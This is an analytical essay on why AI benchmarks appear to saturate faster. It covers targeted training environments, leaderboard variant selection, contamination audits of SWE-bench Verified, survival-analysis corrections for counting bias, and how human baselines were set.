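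If there is no wait and models progress by one unit a month, a 24-unit test lasts 24 months. Preparation for that test worth 8 units would shorten this to 16 months without making models better at anything else.

Developers can now spend heavily on such preparation, and an industry has grown up to supply it. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build reinforcement-learning environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a software project or a spreadsheet program, where a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually automatic, scores the results. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. At those prices, a developer could commission 500 tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified, the number in the benchmark itself, for $100,000 to $1 million. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments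 in a year.

Only a few tests seem likely to attract this kind of attention from every developer. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found that 63.2% of the benchmarks developers highlighted appeared in only one developer's release materials.

Preparing models for specific tests can explain why benchmarks now saturate sooner only if that preparation helps more than it used to, which isn't obvious. Until GPT-3, almost every system trained directly on the examples that came with a benchmark. Since then, budgets have grown, developers have become able to prepare one model for many tests at once, and outsiders rarely learn what the preparation was.

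"Effort" also covers several different things, which should leave different traces.

| Kind of effort | What should appear in the data |
|---|---|
| More attempts by more teams | Records come from many teams, and part of each winning margin disappears on new questions |
| Choosing the best of many variants | The published score is higher than those of the unpublished variants, and tends to fall when someone retests the winner |
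| Training on similar tasks | Scores rise on every test with the same kind of task, including new ones, and rivals catch up if they get the same training |
| Contamination | Scores rise mainly on questions that were public before training, and fall when someone alters the questions |

### More teams and more attempts

Some of the benefit of repeated attempts is luck. Suppose every system entered for a 500-question test has a true score of 75%. The standard error, by Miller's formula, is about 1.9 points, so the best of 10 such systems would score about 78% on average, the best of 100 about 80% and the best of 1,000 about 81%. These figures are too high for real systems, which share many of their mistakes. Luck can lift a score above the human baseline a few months early, but it can't produce a rise as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified, from 33% to 81%.

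Repeated attempts matter more if the teams try different methods, because the winner may then really be better. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, looked for patterns in 1,552 improvements to the best scores on 435 benchmarks. Their data came from Papers With Code and ended in November 2021. They measured each improvement by the change in the log odds of an error, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the error rate. On this scale, cutting errors from 40% to 30% counts as much as cutting them from 10% to 6.7%. They then fitted

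$$\ln x_t = \alpha + \beta \ln t + \varepsilon$$

where $x_t$ is the size of a benchmark's $t$-th improvement and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. The average value of $\beta$ was about −0.57, which makes a typical fourth improvement less than half as large as the first, and a tenth about a quarter as large.

Repeated attempts at a benchmark would produce shrinking gains, since each record is harder to beat than the last. But gains would also shrink if the field were running out of easy ideas.

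The timing of records is more informative. If a record is in the top 10% of possible attempts, beating it takes about ten more attempts. The new record will be around the top 5% on average, so beating that takes about 20. In the full calculation, the gaps between records grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time if the rate of attempts is constant. Erdil and Sevilla instead found that the gaps stayed roughly constant or lengthened slowly.

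Either the number of attempts was growing very fast or later attempts were better than earlier ones. Erdil and Sevilla warn that a model of repeated attempts can fit any series of records if its user is free to choose how the rate of attempts changes, so a good fit is weak evidence. Still, some of the required rates are hard to believe. The most improved benchmark in their data had 13 improvements. To keep the gaps between them constant through extra attempts alone, researchers would have needed over 100,000 times as many attempts per month at the end as at the start. Better methods must explain much of that progress. For a benchmark with four improvements, the factor is only about 20, and extra attempts might be enough to explain the progress. Settling the question would require counting all attempts, including unpublished failures.

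Erdil and Sevilla also inferred that most benchmarks were far from their ceilings, because gains shrank more slowly than in speedrunning, where people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. That inference is weaker than it looks because a saturated test produces no further records, so the data end just when they would have shown a ceiling.

### Choosing the best of many variants

The clearest evidence of variant selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, in which model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$, where $\pi$ is a model's strength. The Arena has no fixed questions and no maximum rating, so it can't saturate the way GLUE did, but it does show how much a developer can gain by entering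 many times.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let some developers test several unpublished variants at once and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. They received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so chance easily explains the difference, but a developer who published only the higher rating would still have gained four places. With the same margin of error, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points on average. The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059,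 with nine models between them. That gap is a little more than chance would usually produce, so one version probably suited the Arena's voters better.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the site. This gives them an interest in the result, though it hardly affects the experiment with identical copies.

On fixed tests, selective reporting seems to be less of a problem. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs and found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested. For GPT-5, the developer's score was 85.7% and Epoch's was 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. This is good evidence against inflated reports, but the comparison wouldn't catch a developer who chose among candidate models by their GPQA scores before release. If the chosen model happens to get a few more of the 198 questions right,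 it will still get them right when Epoch runs the test.

### Training on the same kind of task

Training on similar tasks can add far more than luck or selection. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied it with 56 openly available base models, meaning models that have had only their general pretraining. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. Their regression was

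$$A = \alpha\max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C is the compute used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead over older models with the same pretraining compute.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training and measured the lead again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems.

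| Test | Newer models' lead (points) | Lead after equal training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| AI2 ARC, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the remaining leads was statistically significant. The researchers could also create a lead by giving the extra training to some older models and not others. The trained models then scored 8.6 points higher than the others on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K.

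The last two rows of the table help distinguish this kind of training from contamination. Evaluators normally run AI2 ARC and HellaSwag without listing the options, and score the option that the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had practically no lead in that format. They led only when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does. When the researchers removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead fell to 0.8 points. Models that had memorised MMLU's answers should have kept some advantage in either format, so the newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice questions.

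After the adjustment, the improvement since November 2023 in the best accuracy for a given amount of computing was five to six times smaller. The comparison deliberately excludes gains from using more computing, and the leading models of 2024 used far more than their predecessors, so the reduction doesn't apply to all progress. The timing is also a problem for this view, because R0bk counts MMLU as finished in March 2023, eight months before the study's cutoff. Practices that became common after the cutoff can't have shortened MMLU's life on that list.

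Singh and colleagues found a similar effect on Arena-style questions. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of Arena conversations in the training data (0%, 30% or 70%). On 500 difficult Arena prompts, an AI judge preferred the models' answers to those of Llama 3.1 8B in 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of cases, respectively. MMLU scores didn't improve with more Arena data (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). Some of the gain may come from repeated questions, since 7.3% of the Arena prompts that Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

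By 2026, researchers were producing training tasks for software agents on a very large scale. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a shift from benchmarks used only for evaluation to environments for training. An early collection, SWE-Gym, has 2,438 tasks from real software projects, and SWE-smith has 50,000 generated ones. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on such tasks raised a small Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual from about 32% to 42%. Task quality also matters. In *daVinci-Env* (2026), identical models trained on two different collections scored up to 12.2 points apart when tested in the same way.

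So a developer can gain ten points or more on this type of test without a better base model. These experiments don't show how much of the leading models' improvement came from such training, because their developers don't publish what they train on.

### How SWE-bench Verified became a test of exposure

SWE-bench takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a real bug report with the fix that the project later adopted. AI developers commonly train models on public code, so a model's training data may include the fix, the release notes and the discussion around them.

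OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that rising scores increasingly reflected this exposure. The flawed problems from its audit largely explain why. Of the 138 problems it examined, 35.5% had hidden tests that required a particular way of writing the repair, and 18.8% had tests for features that the problem description didn't mention. In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", though nothing in the description suggests that name. A model that had memorized the original code could pass those tests, which a competent programmer would probably fail.

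Something similar happened with a problem involving Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The problem requires a new setting called "edit_only", which its description doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. For some problems, all three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem text. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, supplied details of the description and the repair. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks in the strongest cases.

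The audit establishes that exposure occurred, but OpenAI didn't estimate how much it raised scores. Exposure explains the benchmark's final months better than it explains the whole rise in scores. In the six months before the announcement, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and by then a large share of the unsolved problems had faulty tests. But the repairs were already public when the benchmark came out, so the models of 2024 had probably seen many of them too, and they still started at about 33%. Larger models may memorize more of their training data, but exposure probably doesn't explain most of the rise.

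OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro and recommended it as a replacement. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

Altering the questions is a more direct check. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites a test called MaxxBench, which slightly changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the altered versions. With so few tasks, chance could explain a drop of about 12 points, so the 15.8-point drop is probably real, although some altered tasks may be harder. The paper also found that some base models could reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that weren't in their input, which is hard to explain without contamination.

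### Popular tests and obscure ones

After accounting for a benchmark's age, Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link between saturation and either citations or appearances in developers' reports. If targeted effort caused saturation, the most popular benchmarks would be expected to saturate first.

This is a reasonable objection, but both measures are poor proxies for training effort. Historians of the field or makers of a rival test may cite a benchmark, while a company that buys 5,000 practice tasks produces no citation by doing so. Appearances in reports are a better proxy, but the sample allows little comparison. Benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues took from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, so truly obscure tests were mostly absent.

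Training on tasks similar to those in one benchmark can also raise scores on others. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, practice on MMLU-style questions closed the gaps on AI2 ARC and HellaSwag too. A developer who targets only a famous multiple-choice test will therefore also improve scores on obscure ones, so a test's popularity will be a poor predictor of saturation even if targeted effort raises scores a lot. An obscure test that saturates along with a famous one is good evidence of general ability only if its tasks are of a different kind.

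### Telling real skill from test preparation

The last difficulty for this view is that targeted training can teach a useful skill. A model that practises on 50,000 software faults may become good at repairing software, and then its high score is accurate. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such training as cheating. They compare it to runners' altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and recommend giving all models the same preparation before comparing them.

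How well the skill transfers probably depends on the task. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that maths problems are easy to produce, but that training on them doesn't improve other abilities as much. The interviewees also expected demand to move towards office work and more realistic software jobs. Developers would have less reason to make that change if they were paying mainly for benchmark scores.

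One way to check for real skill is to use a judge whose standards differ from those of the benchmark's grader. METR did this for SWE-bench Verified by asking four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 repairs written by AI models. Because reviewers' judgments vary and the maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human repairs, METR scaled the models' results to that figure. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their automated score.

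For the effort view, the trend in maintainers' acceptance of repairs matters more than the gap between acceptance and the automated score. If developers were only teaching models to pass the hidden tests, automated scores would rise while acceptance stood still. METR estimated that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. For record-setting models alone, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. Acceptance rose sharply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet later brought better code quality. These results suggest that much of the gain on SWE-bench Verified was real skill, though the score exaggerated how useful the repairs were. They can't rule out contamination, because a maintainer would probably also accept a repair that the model had memorised.

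New tasks would remove that problem if they are really new. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks this by comparing all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-copies and similar meanings. Such a search can distinguish practice on the same kind of task from reuse of the test itself, but only a developer that knows its own training data can run it.

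Researchers could combine these methods to separate preparation from skill. They would give an older and a newer model the same practice at repairing software, then test both on faults reported after their training ended, scoring the repairs with automated tests and maintainers' reviews. If the newer model's lead on the automated tests disappeared, that lead would have come from preparation. If maintainers also accepted more of the older model's repairs than before the practice, the model would have learned a real skill from it.

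## The view that the trend is partly a counting effect

The explanations so far assume that benchmarks saturate sooner than they used to. But a list of saturated benchmarks can show shrinking lifespans even if the typical lifespan hasn't changed. A benchmark released two years ago can be on the list only if it saturated within two years, while one released ten years ago could have taken up to ten.

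Epidemiologists know this problem well. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, describe it in data on people who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March is in the data only if they died within about 16 days, while for symptoms that began on 31 March the limit is about five days. People who fell ill later will therefore seem to have died faster, even if the disease took the same course in everyone.

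The error can be large. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park et al., 2024) cites an estimate of the average incubation period of COVID-19 in early 2020 that rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days when researchers corrected for this effect. In a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, the uncorrected average can be up to 50% too low.

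### Constant lifespans that seem to shrink

Suppose five tests come out in each of January 2018, January 2022 and January 2023. In each group, the tests take 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 months to saturate, so the true average is always 36 months. At the end of 2024, someone lists all the tests that have saturated.

| Released | Months since release | Lifespans on the list | Average on the list | Saturated within 24 months |
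|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 84 | 12, 24, 36, 48, 60 | 36 | 40% |
| January 2022 | 36 | 12, 24, 36 | 24 | 40% |
| January 2023 | 24 | 12, 24 | 18 | 40% |

The average time to saturation on the list halves in five years, even though every date is correct and no saturated test is missing. The longer-lived tests from 2022 and 2023 haven't saturated yet, so they aren't on the list. The last column corrects for this by comparing the share of each cohort that had saturated by the same age, leaving out cohorts that haven't reached that age. Calculating that share requires the total number of tests released, which a list of saturated tests doesn't include.

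Grouping tests by the year they saturated, instead of the year they came out, has a different flaw. If the same number of tests come out every year, the ones that saturate in any given year will have lasted 36 months on average. If the number of new tests doubles every year, the average is only about 22 months, because most of the tests in use are young. A shift from steady output to yearly doubling would therefore cut the average age at saturation by more than a third, even if each test lasted just as long. Charniga and colleagues call the equivalent problem in epidemics dynamical bias. Ott and colleagues found that language benchmarks multiplied between 2015 and 2018, so this bias may have contributed to the impression that tests had started to saturate faster.

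### Keeping unsaturated tests in the count

A test that is still unsaturated after 24 months is useful data, because we know its lifespan is longer than 24 months. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the standard way to use these observations, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers apply to patients who are still alive when a study ends.

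The method works through the ages at which tests saturate. At each age $t_j$, it takes the number of tests that saturate, $d_j$, and divides it by the number that were still unsaturated and under observation just before, $n_j$. The estimated share of tests that last beyond that age is

$$U(t_j) = U(t_{j-1})\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

starting from 1 at release. An unsaturated test counts in $n_j$ for as long as anyone has observed it and then drops out. The table applies this to all 15 tests in the example.

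| Age (months) | Under observation | Saturate | Estimated share lasting longer | Leave unsaturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 | 3 | 80% | 0 |
| 24 | 12 | 3 | 60% | 3 (from 2023) |
| 36 | 6 | 2 | 40% | 2 (from 2022) |
| 48 | 2 | 1 | 20% | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 |

The estimated shares are exactly right. The median is 36 months, the age at which the share falls to half or below. The average for the ten saturated tests alone is 28.8 months.

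Applied to each cohort separately, the method gives a median of 36 months for both 2018 and 2022. It gives no median for 2023 because 60% of that year's tests were still unsaturated when the observations ended. Reporting no median is correct for a cohort that young and more informative than reporting an average of 18 months.

The Kaplan–Meier method can't repair a list such as "Killed by LLM", because the list leaves out unsaturated tests, which makes the data right-truncated. Seaman and colleagues describe a related method that works backwards from the longest lifespans and compares each test only with others that could have lasted as long and still been on the list. With all three cohorts, this method also recovers the true shares. But with only the 2022 and 2023 cohorts, it would estimate that a third of tests saturate by 12 months, two thirds by 24 and all of them by 36, and those data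 would contain no sign that 40% of tests last longer. So a list like this can't establish a typical lifespan if it covers only recently released tests, however it is analysed.

### What the correction does to the recent tests

The Kaplan–Meier method can be used on the seven prominent tests released since late 2023 because they include unsaturated ones. SWE-bench Verified saturated 18 months after release, FrontierMath arguably at 19 months and GPQA Diamond at 24. The other four had not saturated when last measured, at about 11 months for ARC-AGI-2, 13 for the Remote Labor Index, 17 for Humanity's Last Exam and 22 for OSWorld.

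The estimated median is 19 months if FrontierMath counts as saturated and 24 months if it doesn't. The saturated tests alone have a median of 19 or 21 months, so the correction makes little difference. This is because three of the four unsaturated tests left observation before any test had saturated, so they provide almost no information about lifespans of 18 months or more. Only four tests were still under observation at 18 months, and each one that saturated at that age would have moved the estimate by 25 percentage points.

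The method also assumes that tests that leave observation are as likely to saturate later as those that stay. Clark and colleagues give an example that would break this assumption, in which patients withdraw from a trial because they are getting worse. ARC-AGI-2 and OSWorld may break it too, since their scores were rising quickly when last measured. But if both had saturated a month later, the median would still be 19 months with FrontierMath, or 23 without it.

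The counting effect is therefore a poor explanation for the difference between these tests and the 2018–2021 tests on R0bk's list, which had a median of 30 months. The list leaves out tests from those years that were still unsaturated in early 2025, and adding them would raise the older median and make the shortening look larger. The shares saturated within two years, three out of four newer tests against five out of 13 older ones, also suggest some shortening, but with so few tests, chance alone would produce a contrast this strong about one time in four.

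The counting effect is a more convincing explanation for the 12-month median of the 2022 and 2023 tests on R0bk's list, because none of them was more than about three years old when the list ended.

### A survey that includes unsaturated tests

The study by Akhtar and colleagues avoids truncation because it includes benchmarks whether or not they have saturated. Most of its 60 benchmarks came from developers' reports. The researchers found only two more in 186 widely cited papers, then added types that were scarce in the sample, such as multilingual benchmarks.

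Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of the tests, and a second person checked each entry. The study covers 14 properties of task design, data construction and evaluation format. Twenty-nine tests had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The table gives the results for the main properties, with group sizes from the February 2026 version of the paper.

| Property | Groups | Result |
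|---|---|---|
| Access to test data | 52 public, 8 private | Similar saturation |
| Answer format | 28 closed (such as multiple choice), 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only tests more saturated, but 16 months older on average |
| Known faults | 40 with, 20 without | Tests with known faults more saturated, but about 21 months older on average |
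| Questions built from templates | 14 with, 46 without | No significant difference |
| Who wrote the questions | Experts or online workers | Expert-written tests less saturated at similar ages |
| Number of questions | – | Larger tests less saturated |

Several of these results are weaker than they look. With only eight private tests, the analysis could have missed a difference of more than 35 percentage points in the share saturated. The finding that larger tests are less saturated is partly a result of how the index is calculated, because the same gap between two models counts as more meaningful when a test has more questions.

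Popular tests were more saturated in the raw data, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the tests' age. The remaining correlation with saturation was 0.22 for citations, which would occur by chance about one time in eight, and only 0.05 for appearances in developers' reports. The researchers conclude that saturation depends on how long developers have been able to work on a test rather than on how prominent it is.

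The evidence on age is mixed. The researchers call age a strong predictor of saturation, based on a regression that accounted for the other properties and explained 88% of the variation in the index. But 42.9% of tests under two years old are saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five, and the difference isn't significant. A regression with many predictors and only 60 tests can fit its own data very well but generalize poorly to other tests, so the simple percentages are safer evidence.

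### How strict the saturation index is

The study's index can be written as $S = \exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores in standard errors. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal, 0.37 when they are one standard error apart, and 0.02 when they are two standard errors apart.

Using the square root of the number of questions instead of the full number can move a test from low to very high saturation. With scores of 92% and 90% on 1,000 questions, the square root, which is the default, gives a standard error of 7.2 points and an index of 0.93, which is very high saturation. The full number gives a standard error of 1.3 points and an index of 0.09, which is low saturation.

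Neither version of the index matches the usual statistical threshold of about two standard errors. An index of at least 0.7, the threshold for high saturation, requires a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors. If the formula uses the full number of questions, this is far too strict, and many tests whose rankings could be due to chance would count as unsaturated. Using the square root of that number makes the threshold more lenient, especially for larger tests. This version matches the usual rule for a test of about 115 questions, but for a test of 1,000 it labels gaps of up to 3.4 true standard errors as high saturation, even though a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

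The paper gives the details of five tests, which makes it possible to calculate both versions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index (square root) | Index (all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | Below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Below 0.01 |
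| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Below 0.01 |

MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench show the two errors. The top five models on MATH-500 scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap that chance could easily produce, yet the benchmark's index is low when calculated with all questions. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the gap of 3.9 points is almost three true standard errors, but the default index still places it in the high group.

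LiveBench is the only one of the five that reaches 0.7 on both versions, and its top scores are only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues regard this as probable stagnation. In their conference slides, they give the first version of ARC-AGI as another example, where a new kind of model could end the stagnation.

The index describes how a particular group of models compares at one time, a limit that Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also stress in *EvalSafetyGap*, their survey of AI evaluation. The index does not record when a test saturated, or even whether the saturation is permanent, so it can't supply the dates that a Kaplan–Meier estimate needs.

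### Why old tests aren't more saturated

Older tests have had more time to saturate, so it is surprising that only 54.5% of them have, compared with 42.9% of younger tests. If the younger tests are about 12 months old on average and tests saturate at a constant rate, then 57.1% are still unsaturated after one year, and $0.571^5$, or about 6%, should be unsaturated after five. About 94% of the older tests should therefore have saturated. Even if the younger tests averaged 18 months old, the figure would be 85%.

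Newer tests may really saturate faster, which could explain the shortfall. Only 54.5% of the older tests had saturated after five years, which implies a rate of about 15% a year, compared with 43% for the newer ones. At those rates, the median lifespan would have fallen from about 53 months to 15. Other evidence suggests a much smaller fall. R0bk's list gives 30 months for tests from 2018 to 2021, and the main tests released since 2023 have taken about a year and a half to two years to saturate.

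Alternatively, the old tests in the sample may be unusually durable, because developers stop reporting tests that no longer separate their models. This effect would have to be very strong to explain the whole shortfall. If 94 of 100 old tests had saturated and developers kept using the other six, they would have to drop about 87 of the 94 to bring the saturated share down to 54.5%. Developers have dropped many tests, but the sample still includes GLUE, SuperGLUE, SQuAD and HellaSwag, all of which models beat years ago.

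The saturation rate may also fall as a test gets older, even if nothing changes from one cohort to the next. This would happen if some tests were easy for the next generation of models and others were much harder, because the easy ones would saturate first. The figures would fit if 43% of tests saturated in their first year and about 5.5% of the rest did so in each later year. The tests from 2018 and 2019 on R0bk's list show a similar split, with half saturating within 13 months and the rest lasting at least 44 months.

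Chance could also explain part of the shortfall. A figure of 54.5% could come from as few as 11 tests, six of them saturated. If the true first-year rate were 25% instead of 42.9%, about 76% of tests should saturate within five years, but a group of 11 would still include six or fewer saturated tests about one time in ten.

All of these factors could be at work, and the study can't separate them. Anyone who concludes from the flat pattern that lifespans haven't changed, or that newer tests saturate much faster, is assuming something about which old tests stayed in the sample.

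### Age and release date in a single survey

Even with a perfect sample, a survey taken on one date can't show whether older tests differ from newer ones because of their age or because of when people made them. All the tests that are five years old in 2026, for example, came out in 2021.

Researchers who study populations call this the age-period-cohort problem. As *Age, period, and cohort analysis of regular dental care behavior and edentulism* explains, age equals the survey year (the period) minus the birth year (the cohort), so any two determine the third. For benchmarks, an age effect would come from developers having more time to work on a test. A period effect would come from a new model such as GPT-4, which raised scores on tests of all ages at once. A cohort effect would mean that tests released in different years saturate at different speeds.

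Suppose that average saturation, however someone measures it, depends on all three:

$$Y = \alpha A + \pi P + \gamma C, \qquad A = P - C$$

$A$ is age, $P$ is the survey year and $C$ is the release year, while $\alpha$, $\pi$ and $\gamma$ are the sizes of the three effects. In a single survey $P$ is fixed, so a test that is one year older also came out one year earlier, and the difference in saturation between tests a year apart is $\alpha - \gamma$. A flat age pattern means only that $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are about equal. Both could be zero, or saturation could rise by ten points with each year of age while each new cohort is ten points more saturated than the previous one was at the same age. In the second case, the time to saturation would really be shortening, and by a lot, but a single survey would show no trend.

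Health research shows how misleading such surveys can be. *Design and model choices shape inference of age-varying genetic effects* estimates the effect of age on 31 traits in UK Biobank, a large British health study, both by comparing people of different ages and by following the same people as they get older. The two methods gave effects in opposite directions for seven traits, including habits such as smoking and drinking coffee. For the number of medications people take, the effect of age looked about three times as large when comparing different people as when following the same people, because the generations differed in other ways. Heo, Jeon and colleagues (2017) note in *The unrealized potential* that most research on health and ageing has relied on one-off surveys or short follow-ups and ignored differences between generations.

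Repeating the survey would help but wouldn't completely solve the problem. Adding any number to $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ and subtracting it from $\pi$ leaves every prediction unchanged, because $A - P + C$ is always zero. To separate the three trends, researchers need an outside assumption, such as that age has no effect of its own. Without one, the shrinking lifespans of the four tests that ended with GPT-4 in March 2023 look like a cohort effect, even though they came from a single event.

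Researchers can check whether tests now last less time without separating the causes. They could choose all the tests released in certain years, before knowing which would succeed, and record when each one saturates or goes out of use. They could then compare release years by the share of tests saturated after one, two and three years. Akhtar and colleagues suggest a continuously updated index of saturation, which could provide much of this record if it kept following tests after developers stopped reporting results on them.

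## How the choice of human baseline changes the answer

For many well-known benchmarks, the saturation date is the day a model first outscored people. That date depends on which people took the test and under what conditions. The table shows how researchers obtained the human scores for six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Who took the test | How much of it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | One annotator after long practice | 1,500 images | 94.9% |
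| | One annotator after short practice | 258 images | 88.0% |
| GLUE | Crowd workers, majority vote of five | Up to 500 questions per task | 87.1 |
| SuperGLUE | Mostly crowd workers, majority vote of five | 100 questions for most tasks | 89.8 |
| MMLU | Crowd workers | – | 34.5% |
| | Nobody (estimate for experts) | – | 89.8% |
| MATH | Six university students | 20 problems | 40% to 90% |
| GPQA, full set | Specialists in each field | 448 questions | 65%, or 74% without mistakes they later recognised |

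A dash marks a figure not cited here.

### Who the humans were

The 5.1% human error rate on ImageNet comes from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes an experiment in which two annotators chose up to five labels per picture from a list of 1,000, and an answer counted as correct if one of them matched the reference label. The annotator who got 5.1% wrong had practised on 500 images, while the other had practised on 100 and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right label on the list, so much of the difference probably reflects practice.

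Nangia and Bowman called their human baseline for GLUE conservative. Their workers scored 66.4 on judging whether sentences are grammatical, while linguistics doctoral students had scored 71.3 in earlier work. On identifying duplicate Quora questions, the workers fell more than 12 points behind BERT, but they had seen only 20 examples, while BERT had trained on 364,000. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 1,000 examples, it scored below the workers. Part of BERT's lead therefore came from learning how the dataset's makers applied their labels.

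SuperGLUE's human score combines several methods. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that people usually answered only a small sample of each task, while systems answered all of it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions, or 3% of the test. They scored 89.0% and the best system scored 92.4%, but the human score has a margin of error of about six points either way. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour where the researchers disclosed it.

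Because these samples are small, the human average on SuperGLUE has a margin of error of at least a point, by a rough calculation. The best system in 2020 fell short of that average by less than this margin. The dispute over whether SuperGLUE lasted five months or nineteen therefore depends partly on a difference too small for the human data to establish.

MMLU has two human scores that are 55 points apart. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) reports that crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, less than ten points above guessing. It also estimates an expert score of 89.8%. This estimate uses 95th-percentile scores from the real exams behind the questions, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exam, and educated guesses where those scores were unavailable. Hardly anyone could be at the 95th percentile in all 57 subjects, so the estimate describes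 a hypothetical team of experts better than any one person.

*Gemma* (2024), a report on a family of Google models, says that Google's Gemini Ultra was the first model to exceed the expert estimate. *Gemini* (2023) introduced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, 39 months after MMLU's release and nine months after the date on R0bk's list.

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave six students an hour to solve 20 random MATH problems by hand. The students got 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 right. The student who got 8 didn't like mathematics, and one of the two who got 18 was a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad whose only mistakes were in arithmetic. Because there were only 20 problems, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 22% to 61% for the lowest scorer and 70% to 97% for the medallist.

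GPQA also has several human scores, although its makers recruited specialists. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field are reported to score 65% on the full set of 448 questions. Excluding mistakes they recognised afterwards raises this to 74%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question.

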